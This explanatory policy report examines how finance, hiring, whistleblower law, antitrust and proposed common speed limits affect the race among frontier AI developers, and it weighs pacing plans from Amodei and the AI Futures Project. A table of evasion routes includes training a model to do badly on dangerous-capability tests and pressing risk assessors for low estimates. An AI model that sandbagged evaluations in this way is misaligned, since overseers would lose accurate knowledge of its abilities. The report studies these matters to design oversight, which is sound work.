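In 2026, companies must notify US authorities before buying shares or assets worth $133.9 million or more. The law is unsettled on when hiring a team and licensing its technology counts as buying assets (Mintz, 2026).

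In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine whether companies used acquihires to avoid review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Mark Meador, another commissioner, said the agency could investigate such deals even if nobody had filed a notice. In March the agency's top antitrust official said some of them appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026). These statements are a warning of possible action, but they don't create a new reporting duty.

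Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that its merger powers covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which involved a mass hiring. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.

Stricter review could delay an acquihire by weeks or months. It couldn't stop researchers from resigning one by one, at least in California, though the buyer might then no longer pay the start-up's investors for a licence. If review kept a start-up independent, it would preserve a competitor, which may be good for customers but doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports official concern that these deals weaken young competitors, which is a different problem from releasing AI dangerously fast.

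### Who may work where

Visa rules can change a country's supply of AI researchers. The research group MacroPolo studied authors at a major AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. A strict visa policy could remove a large share of the top AI researchers at American institutions.

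Fees are a much weaker restriction on frontier developers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers. The charge is 10 percent of a $1 million salary but only 0.05 percent of a $200 million package. A university or small safety organisation would find it much harder to pay. Such a fee may therefore move researchers towards the richest companies without slowing those companies.

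People whom one country turns away also keep working elsewhere. Britta Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, found that US multinationals responded to H-1B limits by hiring more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. Tight American rules could therefore slow American developers while strengthening their foreign rivals. Loosening the rules only for safety researchers would avoid that problem, but officials would have to judge who qualified, and a researcher admitted this way could later switch to making models more capable.

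### Share awards that survive a pause

A developer could protect employees whose wealth is mostly in its shares by promising them extra shares if a pause lowers the price before their next batch vests.

Suppose an employee expects $2 million of shares this year and the price falls by 20 percent after a pause. Her batch is now worth $1.6 million. To restore its value, the company must increase the number of shares by

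1 ÷ 0.8 − 1 = 25 percent.

If unvested staff shares made up 3 percent of the company and all of them qualified, the extra shares would equal 0.75 percent of the company. Starting from OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation before the pause, those extra shares would be worth $7.5 billion after the fall. Shareholders would bear that cost, but the company would not have to ask hundreds of employees to act against their own financial interests.

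The promise needs limits. Share prices fall for many reasons, so the company could compare its shares with those of other AI developers and compensate staff only for any drop beyond theirs. An outside evaluator should confirm that a safety problem caused the pause, as in the draft loan clause. Executives should probably not qualify, because they could declare a pause to protect themselves from a falling price.

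Even with a full guarantee, a rival whose shares rose during the pause could still offer a researcher more than she had before. Protected awards would therefore work best for short pauses, or when several developers stopped at the same time. Companies could adopt them without a new law, and shareholders would have a reason to accept them if losing the research team would cost more than the extra shares.

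### Staff who report dangers

In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military work drew attention to contracts that banned them from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive told staff Google wouldn't enforce the ban against people who left. Google removed the lifetime element for new employees but didn't change existing contracts.

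British law already overrides such a term when an employee makes a "protected disclosure". The employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of law, a danger to health and safety or a similar failure, so general criticism of a company's speed may not qualify. The conditions are stricter for going to the press than for telling the employer. A researcher who can't afford a lawsuit may stay silent even if a court would refuse to enforce the term.

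California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious AI incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to their managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. It gives weaker protection to other employees, and it doesn't clearly protect someone who gives technical details to a journalist or outside researcher.

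That boundary matters in disputes such as the one between OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A government body with technical staff and secure systems could receive design details without passing them to competitors. Employees would then have a lawful alternative to going public, and companies would have less excuse for treating a warning as a leak.

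These protections don't make a launch less profitable, so they slow a release only if the person who receives the warning can act on it. The European Commission can restrict a model, while California's attorney general can mainly seek fines for breaches of SB 53. Even so, managers have more reason to fix a problem before launch if they expect concealed test results to reach a regulator.

### Posts outside the companies

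Governments can also hire researchers themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has advertised senior research posts at around £145,000 a year. That is high for a British civil servant but a small fraction of what the most sought-after researchers earn at AI developers. Higher salaries would help governments recruit, but many researchers also want computing power and early access to models, and governments can obtain both.

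Moving a few dozen people into public work wouldn't slow companies that employ thousands, unless those few included the people directing major training runs. But it would make it easier to check a company's claim that its model was safe or that it had paused. A researcher on garden leave is an obvious candidate for a temporary post, since a government laboratory doesn't compete with the company she is leaving. She would need that company's permission and would have to stay out of decisions about both it and her next employer.

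## Would a common limit on speed make these pressures harmless?

Most possible rules on finance and hiring would give companies only slightly less reason to hurry, and some could give them more. A government could instead leave these incentives in place and limit how fast any frontier developer may go. Investors could still pay heavily for the leading company, but their money would buy less speed. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe far more than one company's restraint does. No government has imposed such a rule on AI, so claims about its effects on fundraising, computing contracts and hiring rest mostly on argument.

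### Two proposals from 2026

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, divides his plan into three steps:

1. Outside evaluators such as METR work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's, much as government supervisors work inside large US banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on development. These could cover the amount of computing used for training, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.
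3. Democracies seek a wider agreement that includes nondemocratic governments, with inspections to check that everyone complies.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. He thinks the most effective way to slow development is to regulate every US frontier company, because regulation also binds those that won't cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

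The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published five weeks before Amodei's essay, is more specific about what a limit would measure. The table lists the paper's four options and the kind of checkpoint that developers might agree on under Amodei's plan.

| Form of limit | What inspectors would check | Example | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Whether any computing goes into stronger models | All computing serves outside customers | Prepare training data for use afterwards |
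| Computing shares | How each company divides its computing | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Pay an outside firm to generate training data |
| Age limit on AI used in research | When the company finished training the models that help its researchers | At least nine months earlier | Pass research off as ordinary use |
| Risk cap | Outside assessors' estimates of the danger | At most a 1% existential risk per month | Press the assessors for low estimates |
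| Agreed checkpoints | Whether a model has a dangerous ability and has passed the matching safety tests | No further training until it passes | Train the model to do badly on tests of the ability |

The shares in the table would leave 5 percent of computing for research that makes models more capable. Gan's formulas imply that if three companies all kept to 5 percent, the period the formulas cover would last about 33 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 40 percent.

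The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay for all the computing and give the benefit to its rivals. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect used all of it for capability research. It also warns that researchers who must publish everything may avoid testing their company's best methods.

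The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be the best of the options it considers. The cap would reward a company for using a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model, and it would slow development most when the danger was greatest. But it depends on numbers nobody knows how to measure well. METR's existing risk report on AI companies, for instance, contains no numerical estimates.

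The proposed 1 percent also leaves a lot of danger. In the group's example, which Gan borrowed for his baseline, the cap reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for 17 months, the total is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40 percent.

Over 30 months, the total risk would be about 60 percent. A monthly cap therefore doesn't limit the total risk if it makes the dangerous period longer. The AI Futures Project treats 1 percent as an average and expects risk to be lower in the early months, but a regulator would still need a limit for the whole period as well as a monthly one.

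### Where the money would go

If the limit applied to the share of its computing that each developer could use for capability research, investors could still speed up a developer by paying for more chips. If one developer had four gigawatts of computing and another had one, and each could use 5 percent, the larger would have four times as much computing for capability research. On Gan's assumptions, it would work twice as fast. Both companies would have nearly as much reason as before to raise money and sign computing contracts.

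The limit would also loosen by itself as companies grew. Gan assumes that total computing doubles every six months. A company that cut its research share from 50 to 5 percent would be back to its original amount of research computing after

6 × log₂ 10 ≈ 20 months.

An absolute cap, such as a fixed amount of research computing per company, would prevent this. It would also remove most of the research advantage of a larger fleet, so investors would have less reason to pay for one.

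Under a risk cap, a company could pay for better safeguards, show assessors that its risk had fallen, and then develop faster. That would be a more useful way to spend money on speed, but the company could also spend it on winning over the assessors. The AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this pressure.

Share prices provide little evidence about whether a common limit would make these pressures harmless. AI-related shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, but Anthropic later sold its shares for more than it had planned to ask. Investors who expected no binding limit also had no reason to account for one.

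Some limits on research could make releases more frequent. Under the age limit, a company couldn't use a new model in its own research for nine months, but it could sell the model immediately. The AI Futures Project expects companies to release models to the public before using them internally, and considers this an advantage because society would have more time to respond. A company under pressure to show investors a new model could therefore satisfy them while its research slowed.

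### Spare chips and scarce researchers

A cap on research would not cancel the computing contracts, so developers would have to sell the capacity they could no longer use for training. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 29 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing. If the company had raised that to 70 percent of the same total, it would have spent $5.82 billion on serving customers instead of $2.38 billion. Provided it could sell all of the extra capacity, its revenue would have held up unless prices fell by more than

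1 − 2.38 ÷ 5.82 ≈ 59 percent.

Token prices fell by almost that much between May and November without a cap. If several developers moved capacity to serving customers at once, prices could fall much further, and the companies with the largest fixed costs would suffer most. Nobody has yet seen the whole industry do this together.

Companies would also look for research that the cap didn't count. A developer could sell computing to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with it, and buy the data. It could also train its next model on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and have auditors inside each company check for them. But even under a complete pause, staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

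Researchers who can do more with less computing would probably become more valuable under an absolute cap on computing. Today a company can double its research computing by spending more. Under the cap it couldn't, but a researcher who halved the computing needed for each experiment would let it run twice as many. Rivals would have good reason to bid for that person. This is an inference from how a cap would work, since no developer has hired under one.

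Gan finds that companies would have no incentive to race, even without a cap on speed, if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would increase the danger from its own models as much as from its rivals'. Companies would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. They would also have few secret methods to gain by hiring researchers from rivals. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign developers read what they publish. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research, but only as part of an international agreement.

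### Why a voluntary pact is fragile

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no developer could be confident the others would pause too.

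A signed agreement would not remove that doubt. If every company slows by the same amount, they still finish in the same order, so a company that secretly speeds up improves its chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden progress concerns the same problem over time, and OpenAI's three-week silence after it resumed training shows how easily the problem could arise.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for new research on DNA. The article argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do.

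The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with deep access to an American developer, backed by whistleblower protections, could check how it divides its computing power. Checking another government would be harder, because a state could tamper with equipment or hide whole data centres. The group suggests putting monitoring devices on the network connections between chips, but says engineers still have to make these devices robust enough.

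A developer that supports a limit in public may work against it in private. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says technology companies have a long history of paying lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts.

A common limit on speed could cost shareholders enough to justify a great deal of lobbying against it. If a limit delayed all of Anthropic's profits by three months, its shareholders would lose roughly $61 billion at the first day's closing price. Reducing the chance of such a limit by one percentage point would therefore be worth about $610 million to them. Anthropic has asked for regulation, so its managers evidently don't act on this calculation alone, but its rivals and suppliers can do the same calculation.

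### What antitrust law allows

American law makes it risky for rivals to agree to limit their speed, even if they mean well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach known as the *rule of reason*. But they condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. One of these is an agreement simply to limit output, and a court could see a joint slowdown as a promise to produce fewer or weaker products.

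The Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers' association makes safety a weak defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. A company would have to risk years of lawsuits to test this.

Joint work on safety is much easier to defend than a joint slowdown. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow development with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also guarantees that some joint research and standard-setting will be reviewed under the rule of reason, though Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection. Gan notes that even the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

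The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four versions of a plan in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead has assessed how the law might treat them:

- **Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.** This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- **Developers agree to pause together.** A court could condemn this per se.
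- **Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- **The law requires a pause.** The antitrust problem mostly disappears, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals.

A pact to limit speed will hold only if it includes firm promises, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties. These features would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

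Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reports that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Amodei went further in his September essay, mentioning "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

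In 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidelines for cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked for protections for safety work. Guidelines would help companies predict what federal agencies will do, but they wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. An American waiver also wouldn't protect the companies abroad, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that Europe has no equivalent authority they could ask for one. In a November preprint, Gan still treats an exemption for a speed limit as hypothetical, and there is no public sign that the US government has granted one.

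A law that imposed a limit would face legal obstacles. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines two ways to restrict dangerous research. If the government required approval for the research, the main obstacle would be limits on agencies' power to make rules. If it classified the research as secret, it would have to meet the very strict conditions under which courts allow officials to block speech in advance.

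### Who would lose from a limit?

Some critics think the established companies are asking for a cartel. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would stop new competitors from growing, and questions the independence of the evaluators Amodei favours. The evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

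In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

A limit based on computing shares could unintentionally protect large companies. A start-up with no product has no customers, so it couldn't devote 70 percent of its computing to them. A regulator could exempt small developers, but a large company might then do its research through small firms it funds. A risk cap would be fairer to a newcomer with good safeguards, although the assessments would be harder for it to afford than for a large company.

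A limit would also delay any benefits the next models might bring. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants any policy to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Its researchers favour moving resources from the riskiest research to safety and to wider use of current models. But they say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain slowing down would do more good than harm, partly because a government could regulate badly. Using more computing power to serve customers would probably make existing services cheaper, but it would do little for a patient who needs a drug that only a later model could find.

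The Trump administration objects to a slowdown mainly because of China. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for the same reason.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods. On this view, a domestic limit would slow China too, and the United States could speed up again if its lead became too small. The group also thinks that American developers can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China a stronger model to steal.

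These estimates come from supporters of a limit, and they leave little room for error. In Gan's model, the 5 percent research share adds about 15 months, longer than the year China would need to catch up with a halted American industry. American companies would still be advancing during those months, but a government would have to notice a shrinking lead quickly and be willing to lift the limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that a domestic limit can gain only about a year. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the project's longer plan, a "verified slowdown" agreed with China that would spread development over perhaps a decade.

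Mark Zuckerberg disagrees with the other American developers' leaders about the need for any common limit. He cited Meta's delay of its Muse model as an example of a company dealing with a safety concern by itself. Acting alone works for dangers a company can see in its own tests and has a commercial reason to fix, but not for a danger that every company would share and none would bear in full.

### The proposals since October

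Outside evaluation has advanced the furthest. Anthropic has agreed to let METR's staff in, and OpenAI has held a trial. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large could make Accenture reluctant to give Anthropic bad news.

Limits on speed have made much less progress. The White House Accord contains none, and the companies that endorsed Amodei's essay have announced no joint limit. In November both Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models.
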